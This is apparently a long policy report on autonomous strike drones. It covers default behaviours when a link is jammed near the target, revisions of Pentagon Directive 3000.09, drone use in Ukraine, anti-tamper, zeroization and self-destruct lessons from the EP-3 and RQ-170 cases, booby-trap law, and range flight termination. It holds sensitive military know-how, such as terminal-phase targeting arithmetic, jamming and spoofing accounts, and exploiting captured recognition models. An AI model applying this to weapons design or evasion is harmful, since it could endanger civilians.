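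In November 2026 the convention's review conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, the Associated Press reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). The convention works by consensus, so any rule on calling off an attack will need both Russia and the United States to agree.

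## What should a strike drone do if it is jammed in the last seconds?

The law requires attackers to cancel an attack that has become unlawful, but an operator can do so only while the link to the weapon works. With small strike drones, the link often fails just before impact. Many of these drones are one-way weapons, which the operator flies into the target by watching video from a camera on the nose. Jamming transmits radio noise so that a receiver can't pick out the real signal. If it cuts off a drone in its terminal phase, the last seconds of its approach, the software determines what the drone does next, with a live warhead close to people.

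### Why the link fails near the target

Most drone radios need a fairly clear line between the two antennas. A drone usually has one while it cruises high above the ground, but to hit a vehicle it has to come down to the vehicle's height, where hills, trees and houses block the signal. Armies also put jammers around likely targets. At the end of its flight, a drone may be ten kilometers from its operator and a few hundred meters from a jammer, so even a weak jammer can drown out the operator's commands.

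The cause of the lost link affects what the operator can still see. A hill usually blocks signals in both directions, so the video stops too. A jammer beside the target mainly disrupts the drone's receiver, so the operator may still get the video. They may watch a car pull up beside the target and be unable to intervene.

Unlike a Reaper, the drone also can't wait long for the signal to return. At 30 meters per second it covers 90 meters in three seconds, so when it is near the target, waiting amounts to continuing the attack.

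Onboard target tracking lets a drone continue its attack in that time without radio contact. The operator marks an object on the video, and software on the drone follows the object from one image to the next and steers towards it. The software doesn't need to identify the object. Recognition is a separate ability that uses a learned component to find and label objects of a certain type, such as tanks. Tracking alone lets a drone finish an attack that a person began, but a drone that can also recognize targets could start a new one.

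### Ten seconds, one truck

Suppose an operator locks a drone's tracker onto an army truck, and the link fails when the drone is 300 meters away, flying at 30 meters per second. In the 10 seconds the drone needs to cover that distance, a truck driving at 10 meters per second moves 100 meters. If the drone flies to where the truck was when the link failed, it explodes 100 meters behind the truck. If it flies to where the truck should be by then, and the driver brakes to a halt within two seconds, it explodes 90 meters in front. If the truck is crossing the drone's path and the tracker holds, the drone flies about 318 meters and hits the truck after 10.6 seconds.

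Even with a working link, the operator could not have used all of those 10 seconds. This example assumes that the operator needs 5 seconds to respond, as with the missile in the previous section. If the warhead is dangerous within 20 meters and the drone can accelerate sideways at 10 meters per second squared, the drone needs 2 more seconds to get clear, so the operator has to see the problem at least 7 seconds before impact. The table shows how much usable control the operator loses when the link fails at different distances.

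| Link fails at | Time to impact | Truck can move | Usable control lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 5 s | 50 m | None |
| 300 m | 10 s | 100 m | 3 s |
| 600 m | 20 s | 200 m | 13 s |
| 1,500 m | 50 s | 500 m | 43 s |

If a drone is jammed within about 210 meters of a firmly tracked truck, continuing the attack is no more dangerous to bystanders than it would be with a working link, because an order to abort would arrive too late anyway. At 1,500 meters, someone with a working link could have stopped the attack at any point in the next 43 seconds. Continuing can therefore be a reasonable default in the last few seconds but a bad one in the last minute, so the drone needs an estimate of its distance to the target.

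The operator chose a particular truck in a particular place, with certain people around it. That choice still holds if the drone is following the same truck and nothing important around it has changed, but either condition can stop being true within seconds.

The truck's identity becomes doubtful when the tracker loses sight of it, for instance behind a row of trees. Let v be the trucks' top speed, d the distance to the nearest similar truck and t the time out of sight. Each truck can move up to vt, so the software can confuse the two if

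2vt ≥ d

If trucks are 40 meters apart and can travel at up to 10 meters per second, a drone that loses track of its target for two seconds could mistake another truck for it. If the nearest similar truck is 500 meters away, the two trucks would need 25 seconds to meet, which is longer than the whole attack. The drone can therefore safely pick up a lost truck again on an empty road but not in a convoy, and it could record which case applies when the operator locks onto the target.

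The surroundings can change even if the tracker never loses the truck. If the truck is moving at 10 meters per second, a car driving towards it at 15 meters per second from 250 meters away when the link failed could be beside it at impact 10 seconds later. On an open plain, the operator would probably have seen the car, and the decision to strike is still sound after 10 seconds, but on a village street that decision may be out of date after two. If the truck's crew get out and surrender, the attack also has to stop, but a tracker that only follows a shape won't detect a surrender.

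The same arithmetic applies to longer gaps. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. At 10 meters per second, a tank could be anywhere within 12 kilometers of where it was seen, an area of about 450 square kilometers. The article says it is uncertain whether the swarm should be allowed to hunt the individual tanks, and argues that doing so would break the chain of human judgment behind the original order. The commander approved an attack on one formation, and a lone tank found 8 kilometers away may belong to another unit or to the commander's own side.

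### Six possible defaults

| Default | Danger to civilians | Danger to own troops | Effect on the mission | What the drone must detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue to the locked target | Anyone who has come near it since the link failed | Low, if the operator identified it correctly | Usually succeeds | The same object without a break, and ideally people near it |
| Continue on the last course | Anyone where the course ends | High near the front line | Succeeds only if the target is stationary | Only its own heading and height |
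| Search for a new target | High wherever civilians are present | High if both sides use similar vehicles | May hit something else of value | What an object is, whose it is and who is nearby |
| Break off and loiter | Anyone below, especially when the battery runs out | The same, if it retreats towards them | Delayed, and a moving target may escape | Its position, its battery level and whether the link is back |
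| Crash in a chosen place | Low, if the place is still empty | Low, if they know the place | Fails | Its position, and ideally whether anyone is there |
| Disarm and come down | Low at first, but leaves an unexploded munition | The same | Fails, and the enemy may recover the drone | Whether the warhead has really disarmed |

If a drone has a firm track on its target when it is jammed in the last few seconds, the best default is to continue the strike. The military case for continuing is also strong at longer distances. If every drone broke off when it lost its link, a jammer would protect everything around it, and the enemy would put one on every vehicle. An artillery piece that survived this way could keep shelling the troops who sent the drone.

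Breaking off can also endanger civilians. Suppose that 40% of drones hit their targets if they complete their attacks, and that jamming affects half of them. If jammed drones continue and hit just as often, a unit launches two and a half drones for each hit, and one and a half of them miss. If jammed drones break off, it launches five for each hit. One and a half still miss, but another two and a half break off with a live warhead. This cautious default wastes only money and time if those drones come down in empty fields, but it may be more dangerous than continuing if they come down in villages.

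A jammed drone keeps flying on its last course if nobody has programmed a better response. This may be good enough against a parked vehicle, since a two-degree error over 300 meters is a miss of only about 10 meters. If the target is a moving truck, the warhead lands somewhere nobody decided to attack. The only advantage of this response is that the drone needs to detect almost nothing, so few sensor failures can affect it.

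Searching for a new target requires the most from the drone. Suppose its recognition program labels 90% of military vehicles correctly and mistakes 5% of civilian ones for military. If the search area contains four military vehicles and six civilian ones, about 8% of the vehicles it labels as targets are civilian. In a village with one military vehicle and forty civilian ones, the figure is 69%, although the program is equally accurate in both places. A vehicle's type also doesn't establish whose it is. Ukraine and Russia both use Soviet-designed tanks, and each has captured vehicles from the other.

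This default is easiest to defend where everything in the area belongs to the enemy and civilians are unlikely to be present. But an enemy may learn to exploit a drone that looks for new targets whenever it loses its link, because jamming the link gives the enemy some influence over when and where the drone starts looking. In a June 2026 letter to the defense secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego warned that adversaries could manipulate hastily fielded weapons into causing incidents, so that host countries would restrict US bases or overflights.

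Breaking off works best when the target is stationary. A parked truck will probably still be there in a minute, so the drone loses little by backing away and letting the operator look again. A quadcopter can stop and fly back to the last place where it had a signal. A winged drone that can turn at 10 meters per second squared needs about 9 seconds to fly a half-circle with a radius of 90 meters. It can turn round before it reaches the target if it starts 300 meters away, but from 50 meters it can't avoid flying past. The main limit is the battery. A small drone may have only a few minutes of power left when it reaches the target, so it needs another default for when the battery runs low.

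That final default could be to crash in a chosen place or to disarm. The crash site should be somewhere the drone will pass on its way in, so that it can find the place again even if the enemy is also jamming satellite navigation. Disarming matters most if the drone might come down among people, although a three-kilogram drone at 30 meters per second can kill someone even if its explosive doesn't go off. Disarming also leaves a drone that a child or an enemy engineer could pick up.

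These defaults work better in sequence. A sensible order would be for the drone to continue its attack if the tracker has never lost the target, the drone is within a distance of it set before launch, and the target is still inside an approved area. Otherwise the drone should go back to where it last had a signal and wait. If the link doesn't return before the battery reaches a set level, the drone should disarm and crash in the chosen place. The distance limit could be short near houses and longer over open ground. The operator also needs to know which settings are active.

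### The sentence that disappeared

The United States once had an explicit rule for part of this problem. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), better known as Directive 3000.09, classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon can select its own targets, while a semi-autonomous one is meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

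The 2012 directive requires semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if communications degrade or fail, they do not "autonomously select and engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an authorized operator hasn't already selected. The Department of Defense kept this wording when it reissued the directive in 2017 with changes it described as administrative.

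Under this wording, a jammed drone could continue to the locked truck but could not search for another one. It could also keep flying on its last course, even if it then hit someone no operator had chosen, because it would not be selecting anything. The requirement didn't cover loitering, crashing or disarming.

It was also only a condition for avoiding a special review by three senior officials, not an outright ban. A program that wanted a drone to pick new targets when jammed could have asked those officials for approval, and the deputy secretary of defense could have waived most of the review in cases of urgent military need.

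The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the earlier directive, omits the sentence. But a drone that searches for new targets after losing its link still can't avoid the senior review by being classed as semi-autonomous, because that exemption now covers only weapons "without any modes of operation" in which they are meant to act autonomously. The two editions therefore lead to much the same result for a drone designed to search.

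Both editions of the directive require a weapon that can't complete an engagement in line with its commander's and operator's intentions to either terminate it or go back to the operator. The 2012 edition required the weapon to "seek" the operator's input before continuing, while the stricter 2023 edition requires it to "obtain" that input. A jammed drone in that situation can't receive input, so it must terminate the engagement. The 2023 edition also limits the engagement to an intended area and an intended time. If the truck drives out of the approved field into a village, the drone should break off. The directive doesn't specify what the drone should do after that.

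The omission matters more for mistakes than for deliberate searches. Suppose the tracker loses the truck behind some trees and locks onto another truck. The weapon still counts as semi-autonomous because nobody intended the switch. In 2012 the designers of an armed drone had a specific duty to prevent such a switch when communications failed. Since 2023 they have had only a general duty to reduce failures, including those caused by jamming, to an acceptable level.

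The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon also leaves some room for locking on again. It includes munitions that find their target after launch, as long as tactics maximize the chance that only the selected targets are in view when the seeker switches on. A drone that searches for the truck it lost probably fits this description if the road is otherwise empty, but probably not if the truck is in a busy convoy.

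Commentators paid little attention to the missing sentence. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the revision, called it "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, goes through the new text line by line in *NOTEWORTHY* without mentioning the sentence, although he says he comments only on the most significant changes. He considers a new definition of "specific target group" the most significant clarification. A particular formation of tanks qualifies as a group, but a particular model of tank does not. By this definition, a drone that attacks any tank of a given model when jammed is not semi-autonomous.

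Human Rights Watch was more critical of the revision and objected to the removal of several references to "control", but it concluded that the policy had not changed radically. Its analysis doesn't discuss the sentence on lost communications. Perhaps these readers found the sentence redundant, since a weapon that picks its own targets is autonomous by definition. That is reasonable for drones designed to search for targets, but it overlooks trackers that switch to the wrong truck by mistake.

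On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise the directive again and requires a review every year after that. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the reviews are meant to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. The deadline for the revision was 3 September, but no new text appears to be public as of early December.

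DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the letter in which Gallego asked how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire and civilian harm while rewriting its policy so quickly. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defense official says the department maintains in the directive that a human operator "has always been in the loop". But the 2023 text requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment" and allows autonomous weapons after review, and an operator whose drone has lost its link is out of the loop under any policy.

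Congress may also intervene. The Senate's defense bill would write some of the directive's testing requirements into law. The House Armed Services Committee's version would instruct the Pentagon to update the directive but leave it more discretion, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

Even if the Pentagon restored the 2012 sentence, its effect would depend on what counts as an operator's selection. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. If software proposes a truck as a target and a busy operator accepts it with one click, a jammed drone that continues to that truck complies with the 2012 wording, but the attack involves much less human judgment than the wording suggests.

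### What drones do in Ukraine

Ukraine and Russia both use drones that avoid radio jamming by trailing a thin optical fiber back to the operator. Russia began using them widely in 2024, and both sides had them in large numbers by 2025. The operator sees the target until impact and can turn the drone away if there is time, even when it is below the treetops or next to a jammer. This is the best solution to last-second jamming, because it keeps a person in control and doesn't require the drone to recognize anything. But the spool adds weight, and the fiber limits the range and can snag or break. If it breaks 300 meters from the truck, the drone needs a default just as a radio-controlled one does.

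US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover munitions that an operator guides manually, and it gives wire-guided munitions as an example. A fiber-optic drone that a person steers all the way to impact is probably exempt too. Adding a tracker that takes over when the fiber breaks would probably bring the drone under the directive.

Tracking modules are the other common answer to jamming, but their makers claim more than the independent evidence supports. In July 2025 the software company Auterion announced a Pentagon contract to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits, which it says let drones follow moving targets despite jamming. The contract is evidence of demand for such modules but doesn't establish how well they work. In a March 2025 report, CSIS estimated that autonomous navigation raises the share of attacks that succeed from 10–20% to 70–80%, though the estimate did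 not come from a controlled trial. Researchers at RUSI, a British defense think tank, estimated in February 2025 that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets. Their figure covers every cause of failure, including bad weather and poor piloting, so it can't show how many attacks a tracker would have saved.

Public accounts of particular weapons give some idea of their defaults.

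| Weapon | Reported behavior without a link | Basis for the report |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian quadcopters in Operation Spiderweb, June 2025 | Continue towards targets that operators selected | Accounts of the operation |
| Russian V2U, since February 2025 | Can reportedly find, select and attack targets by itself | Ukrainian intelligence |
| Switchblade 600, earlier versions | Can pursue a target that the operator selected | Descriptions of the weapon's design |
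| Altius 600 and 700 | Not public, but an operator must approve each attack | Anduril's chief executive, 2023 |
| Kargu-2 in Libya | May have attacked without a connection to an operator | A 2021 UN report, whose implications the maker disputes |

Operation Spiderweb was a Ukrainian drone attack on airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators still chose the final target groups on their screens, but the drones could adjust their flight after losing the signal, identify and prioritize targets with onboard software, and detonate on impact. This seems like continuing to the target the operator chose, although software that prioritizes targets within a group makes part of that choice itself. The conditions were also unusually favorable, because parked aircraft are stationary and easy to recognize, and few civilians are present on a military airfield. The attack is therefore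 poor evidence of how the same software would perform against a truck in a village.

The clearest report of a drone that could search for a new target when jammed is about the V2U. But the report comes from Ukraine, Russia's opponent, which has reasons both to study the weapon carefully and to make it sound alarming. A drone that can select its own targets may also be flying with that function switched off. For example, Just Security reports that Anduril's Altius can carry out an entire mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must decide whether to engage or abort. An Altius used this way can't attack if the link fails before the operator approves the attack. The public accounts don't cover what it does if the link fails just afterwards.

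The earlier Switchblade 600 comes closest to the ten-second example. Its guidance system could follow a selected target after losing connection, but operators mostly flew the weapon and gave up control only for the final dive. This keeps the period without human control short, but the operator needs a good last look at the target before the dive.

None of these accounts establishes how often a jammed drone hits the wrong thing. Success rates don't measure this either, because they may count any explosion near a vehicle as a hit, and if the video has failed, the operator can't see the last seconds. Both armies often send a second drone to film an attack from above, and its recording could show whether the first drone hit the vehicle the operator had locked onto.

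## What should a weapon do when the enemy may capture it?

If a jammed drone breaks off its attack and crashes, the enemy may capture it. To keep anything useful from surviving, designers add ways to erase the drone's data or destroy its hardware, but these can cause accidents. A drone that erases its data too early can't navigate home, and an explosive charge meant to destroy the drone may kill the person who finds it.

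### What a captor gains

Ukraine's military intelligence service publishes a database of the foreign parts it finds in Russian weapons. *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the database held 6,377 component records in mid-November 2026. Nine were for Nvidia parts, found in weapons that include the V2U, a Russian drone that can reportedly pick its own targets. According to the service, the V2U's computer is a Chinese model that uses Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small module for running AI software on board (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*).

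Defence Intelligence of Ukraine (2026) reports in *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia’s new Monochrome missile* that a Russian cruise missile contained the same module. The service concludes only that the missile may use AI, because a computer module can run many kinds of software. Recovered software reveals more. Katola (2026) reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that Ukrainian investigators found a Jetson Orin in the drone's wreckage with its object-recognition code unencrypted and still readable.

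| What the captor gets | What the captor can do with it | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic keys | Read messages, or answer an identification query as a friend | Until the owner replaces them |
| Software and stored routes | Learn the drone's defaults and where it goes when it loses its link | Until the next update or change of route |
| A trained model | Learn what it recognizes, and test decoys and camouflage against it | Until the owner retrains it and updates the whole fleet |
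| Sensors and radios | Copy them, or build better jammers | Often years |
| A working weapon | Use it against its former owner | Until somebody fires it or it breaks |

The problem in the third row is the newest. An engineer with a copy of the enemy's model can try thousands of camouflage patterns in an office, whereas a vehicle crew that tries them out in battle risks its life each time. If every drone in the fleet carries the same model, capturing one drone exposes the whole fleet to this kind of testing.

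### Three kinds of protection

Anti-tamper measures make a captured system harder to study or alter. *Anti-Tamper*, an entry on the US defense procurement reference site AcqNotes, defines them as meant only to "deter and/or delay" exploitation. They protect systems that the United States develops with partners, sells abroad or loses control of. The US Department of Defense's *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015) makes the Secretary of the Air Force responsible for carrying out anti-tamper policy across the department. The department also requires anti-tamper mechanisms in autonomous weapons, in proportion to the harm that an unintended engagement or an outsider's interference could cause.

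Zeroization means erasing keys, software or data so that a captor can't recover them. In March 2023 a Russian fighter hit an American Reaper over the Black Sea, and the Reaper's operators brought it down in the water. CNN reported that they had wiped its sensitive software remotely. The conditions for zeroization were unusually good because the link still worked, a person could decide when to erase, and the aircraft was certain to be lost.

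Self-destruction targets the hardware itself but often fails to destroy all of it. In May 2011 American commandos blew up a helicopter that had crashed during the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound. The tail survived, and photographs of it revealed a stealth design that the public had never seen.

### Forty minutes over the South China Sea

The best-documented attempt to destroy secrets in a hurry was made by the crew of a US Navy EP-3E, a propeller aircraft that intercepts radio and radar signals. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with the aircraft about 70 miles from the Chinese island of Hainan. The EP-3E fell 14,000 feet before the pilot, Lieutenant Shane Osborn, regained control and landed at a Chinese air base on the island, saving all 24 people on board.

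The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017) draws on a secret report by the Navy and the National Security Agency (NSA). The investigators thought the 40 minutes between the collision and the landing were enough to destroy or throw out everything sensitive. A crew member said only about 20 minutes were left once Osborn had decided to land. Only one person on board had taken part in an in-flight destruction drill. The crew had no shredder, so they tore up paper by hand and scattered the pieces. The fire ax was too blunt to be much use on equipment, so they dropped laptops, stamped on them and bent them across a chair. This damage would not have stopped anyone from recovering the data.

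The aircraft's crew threw some keys, codebooks and two laptops out of a hatch, but 16 cryptographic keys and the most sensitive computers stayed on board. They cleared the memory of the devices that encrypted the aircraft's voice and data traffic. The built-in erase function worked much better than smashing equipment.

According to CBS News' *China 'Likely' Saw U.S. Secrets*, a Navy investigation concluded that Chinese officials had probably found some classified material. Naval History and Heritage Command's *EP-3 Collision, Crew Detainment, Release, and Homecoming* describes the material as "a large amount". The Navy and NSA investigators rated the losses medium to low, but their assessment was incomplete because nobody had kept a full list of what was on board.

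The aircraft didn't need to carry much of the exposed material. It had nearly a month's supply of top-secret keys for a ten-hour mission, and personal details of several dozen intelligence staff who weren't on the flight. US authorities replaced that day's keys within 15 hours. Replacing a key for authenticating GPS data took nearly two weeks because it had 250,000 users. Carrying only one day's keys would have protected the rest without the need to destroy them.

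Some former officers said that Osborn should have ditched in the sea. Osborn replied that this would have killed everyone on board, and the investigators praised the landing. His objection doesn't apply to an uncrewed aircraft, and ditching one in deep water is often the simplest way to keep it from being captured.

### The drone that came down in Iran

In early December 2011 Iranian state television showed an apparently almost intact RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy American surveillance drone. The CIA had lost it near the Afghan border, and it had come down about 140 miles inside Iran, though how it got there is still disputed.

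An Iranian engineer gave one explanation in the Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. He said that Iranian specialists jammed the drone's link, which put it on autopilot, and then sent false GPS signals. By his account, the drone landed in Iran because its navigation system placed it over its home base in Afghanistan, and its underside was damaged because the two places differed in altitude by a few meters. Experts who spoke to the newspaper found this plausible, but a senior US official told Fox News that the claim was "ludicrous". Some American engineers noted that the RQ-170 navigates mainly by instruments that measure its own motion. This weakens the Iranian engineer's account but doesn't rule it out, because aircraft often use GPS to correct such instruments.

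Air & Space Forces Magazine reported at the time that American officials unofficially blamed a malfunction. The Los Angeles Times' *Drone that crashed in Iran may give away U.S. secrets* quotes the analyst Loren Thompson, who thought a mechanical fault was the most likely reason the drone had neither flown home nor destroyed itself. Thompson expected the Iranians to have "a pile of wreckage". The aircraft shown on television did not look like wreckage, although some US officials said it had broken into three pieces and Iran had reassembled it.

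If Iran falsified the RQ-170's position, a rule to erase data or self-destruct on landing outside friendly territory would not have worked, because the drone's computer would have recorded a landing at home. If a fault brought the drone down, the same fault may have disabled any self-destruct mechanism. The trigger for such a mechanism therefore needs its own source of information and its own power supply, like any backup channel. No public evidence establishes whether this RQ-170 carried a self-destruct charge.

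The engineer also said the Revolutionary Guards who recovered the drone knew it might be rigged to explode, but "were so excited they could not stay away". If it had been rigged, the explosion could have killed them.

President Obama asked Iran to return the aircraft, and Iran refused. Former vice president Dick Cheney said Obama should have ordered an air strike inside Iran to destroy it on the ground. In February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone whose design, according to Israeli media, was largely based on the RQ-170. This suggests that Iran learned at least the aircraft's shape, but it doesn't show how much Iran recovered from its computers.

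### Erasing too early, exploding too late

Designers have to decide what event triggers erasure. A lost link is a poor trigger if few of the drones that lose their link are captured. If one in fifty ends up in enemy hands and every drone erases its memory as soon as the link drops, 49 of every 50 erasures are unnecessary, and each can lead to the loss of an aircraft. Without its keys, a drone can't decode its operator's commands when the signal returns, or identify itself to a friendly missile battery on the way home. Without its stored route, it can't return at all.

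If a drone waits until the crash to erase its data, the impact may cut the power first, so it makes sense to erase in stages. The drone can erase recorded video and old messages early, keys once it has no prospect of getting home, and navigation data last. A strike drone needs its recognition model until impact, so the model may survive if the warhead fails to detonate. Encrypting stored software from the start gives some protection without a last-second decision.

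Erasure also removes information that the owner may want. In its 2021 guide, the Department of Defense suggests that designers consider keeping the last known state and configuration so that the drone and its controllers can recover from a serious failure. Accident investigators want the same records. An encrypted log that only the owner can read would satisfy the owner's investigators but would not help outside investigators, like those who examined the code of the Russian drone after it killed three people.

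The guide's advice on self-destruction is stricter. The drone should alert the operator before it destroys itself, and the operator should be able to override it. Self-destruction should not damage other uncrewed systems or leave unexploded ordnance. But an alert requires a working link, and capture is most likely when the link is dead. The drone then has to either destroy itself without anyone checking who is nearby or stay intact. The guide partly addresses this problem by letting operators choose places in advance for recovery, self-destruction or sterilization (making a munition permanently unable to function). Like a route home, such a place can become unsuitable after it is chosen.

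The danger to the owner's own people is greatest in the workshop, where a tamper sensor may not distinguish a mechanic opening a panel from an enemy engineer doing the same. The guide therefore gives the example of a maintenance state that turns off tamper detection and response so that they can't release a weapon by accident. A captor would want to use that state too, so selecting it has to require something that isn't on the drone, such as a code.

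### What mines reveal about self-destruction

The best public figures on how often self-destruction works are for landmines. Amended Protocol II, a 1996 addition to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, requires that no more than 10% of activated anti-personnel mines scattered by artillery or aircraft fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, typically a battery that runs down. With both mechanisms, no more than one mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

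If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may still be lying there after a month, and up to 10 may still work after four months. The other 990 won't explode when someone steps on them, but they still contain explosive, and a clearance crew can't tell them from the 10 by looking.

Results in the field have been worse than makers and armies promised. American forces scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War. The Pentagon put the failure rate at about one in 10,000, which would have left about a dozen unexploded. In 2002 Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, reported that a contractor clearing part of Kuwait had found roughly 1,700. That is 1.4% of all the mines used, more than 100 times the Pentagon's rate, and the real share was higher if others lay outside the contractor's area. It is still well within the protocol's 10% limit. That limit covers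 only activated mines, and some of those found may never have armed.

Results for bomblets are similar. Israel's M85 has a self-destruct fuze, and 1 or 2% of them failed in tests. A study published by Norwegian People's Aid, a mine-clearing charity, estimated that about 10% failed in Lebanon in the 2006 war. Drones' self-destruct mechanisms may fail even more often, because a crash can break them, whereas engineers design mines and bomblets to survive hitting the ground.

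Even a reliable self-destruct mechanism can't protect a design for long if an army loses many drones. If each lost drone independently destroys itself with probability r, and the enemy recovers every drone that fails to, the chance that the enemy gets at least one intact after n losses is 1 − rⁿ.

| Share that destroy themselves | After 10 losses | After 100 losses | After 1,000 losses |
|---|---|---|---|
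| 90% | 65% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

The enemy needs only one intact drone to learn a sensor design or trained model that the whole fleet shares. If each drone has its own keys, though, a capture exposes only that drone's keys. Self-destruct charges endanger civilians, and the danger grows with every drone lost. If 90% of the charges work, 1,000 lost drones leave 100 wrecks with live charges. A charge is therefore easier to justify on a few expensive aircraft than on thousands of cheap drones, whose design the enemy will learn anyway.

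### When a wreck becomes a booby trap

Some designs would make the drone explode when someone picks it up. Amended Protocol II defines a booby trap as a device designed or adapted to kill or injure that works unexpectedly when a person disturbs or approaches an apparently harmless object, or does something apparently safe. So a mechanism that only burns out a circuit board isn't a booby trap, even though it may injure someone's fingers. A charge large enough to kill everyone near the wreck is hard to explain as a way to keep a circuit board from the enemy.

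The object also has to look harmless. A soldier who finds a crashed strike drone with a visible warhead can see the danger, but a small camera quadcopter looks like a toy. The protocol bans booby traps in the form of apparently harmless portable objects "specifically designed and constructed to contain explosive material". Lawyers disagree about how far this ban reaches. On a narrow reading, which the US military's law of war manual supports, the rule is aimed at manufacturing such objects, so a soldier who wires a grenade to an existing drone does not break it. The question arose in September 2024, when thousands of pagers belonging to members of the Lebanese movement Hezbollah exploded, killing several people, including at least two children. UN human rights experts called the attack a violation of international law, while some lawyers argued that the ban didn't cover it.

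Other rules apply even on the narrow reading. The protocol forbids attaching booby traps to children's toys, to the wounded or dead, and to medical equipment. In a town where ground forces aren't fighting and don't seem about to, an army may use booby traps only on or close to a military objective, or with protection for civilians such as warnings or fences. An army must also record where its booby traps are and clear them after the fighting ends, which it can't do for a rigged drone that disappeared after losing its link.

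A drone that lies on the ground and explodes when someone touches it also resembles an anti-personnel mine. Under the protocol, a mine is anti-personnel only if its makers "primarily" designed it to explode near or in contact with a person, so a drone built to attack trucks probably doesn't count. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines, leaves "primarily" out of its definition, so its members run a greater risk of breaking the law by rigging a drone this way. The United States and Russia aren't members. The Department of Defense also excludes mines and unexploded ordnance from its directive on autonomous weapons, so the directive's safeguards may no longer apply to a drone that has become one of these.

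One of the protocol's rules for mines would be a sensible model for drones. If a mine deactivates itself after a time, any device that makes it explode when handled must not keep working longer than the mine. Similarly, a drone's tamper charge could be designed to stop working once the secrets it protects are out of date. After the Hainan landing, that day's keys were out of use within 15 hours and the GPS key after nearly two weeks, but a tamper charge without a time limit could still kill a farmer years later.

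## How are weapons stopped in tests, and would the same device serve in combat?

A drone that destroys itself to avoid capture may kill anyone who has come to look at it. A test range avoids this problem by moving people away before the flight. If a missile goes astray, the range can bring it down on empty ground, so destruction is a safe state there. The range does this with a flight termination system, which ends the flight of a test vehicle that is likely to leave its safe area.

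US ranges have a detailed public standard for termination systems. A weapon that kept its system in combat would lose much of what makes termination safe in tests, because that belongs to the range.

### Keeping a missile inside its lines

Before a test, safety staff work out the hazard area, which is the land, sea and airspace where the vehicle or its wreckage might come down, and keep people out of it. During the flight, they track the vehicle while a computer recalculates the predicted impact point, which is where the vehicle would land if its engine stopped at that moment. Limit lines on a map separate the planned path from the places the range must protect. If the predicted impact point crosses a limit line, the range safety officer ends the flight.

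Waiting for the missile itself to cross the line would be too late. Ignoring air resistance and the height already gained, a missile climbing at 45 degrees with speed v would land at a distance of

v² / g

where g is 9.8 meters per second squared. At 1,000 meters per second that is about 102 kilometers. If the missile is gaining 20 meters per second every second, the predicted impact point moves outwards at 2 × 1,000 × 20 / 9.8, or about 4 kilometers per second, four times as fast as the missile. An officer who takes three seconds to act lets it move 12 kilometers, so the limit line has to be at least that far from the nearest town. The equipment on board adds a further delay. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), known as RCC 319, notes that most ranges accept up to a quarter of a second, or about another kilometer.

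The council is a body of US test ranges, and its standard keeps control of the device away from the program that built the missile. Range staff operate the consoles, and people from the program can't trigger the system without the range staff's approval. This is sensible because an engineer who has spent years on a missile may want to give it a few more seconds to recover.

On the vehicle, the system has its own receiver and power source, so a fault in the steering or the main computer can't disable it. It accepts a command to terminate only after a command to arm. No single failure may stop it from working, which usually means two complete sets of receiver, battery and cables, mounted apart. The standard also requires a radio signal at least 16 times as strong as the receiver needs, across 95% of the directions around the vehicle.

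A weapon can be terminated without an explosion. A rocket's termination system has to stop the thrust and break up or disperse the propellant without detonating it. For aircraft, the council suggests that moving the control surfaces to prevent gliding may be better than using explosives. Either way, the action has to be irrevocable once it starts.

### When the signal stops, or nobody sends one

A termination command has no effect if the vehicle doesn't receive it, so some vehicles carry a fail-safe that ends the flight when the termination signal is lost. Under a lost-link profile, by contrast, an aircraft that loses contact with its operator keeps flying.

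The fail-safe also waits for a set time before it acts. Suppose a target drone is flying at 250 meters per second, 1,000 meters up and 6 kilometers from the edge of the hazard area. Without air resistance it would fall for about 14 seconds and travel 3.6 kilometers on the way down. That leaves 2.4 kilometers, so the timer has to run out in less than 10 seconds.

Because a brief loss of signal can destroy a healthy vehicle, the standard lets designers connect the two receivers so that a lost signal ends the flight only when both have lost it. A deliberate command to end the flight needs only one working receiver. In the earlier voting table, these are the "all must agree" rule for lost signals and the "any is enough" rule for commands.

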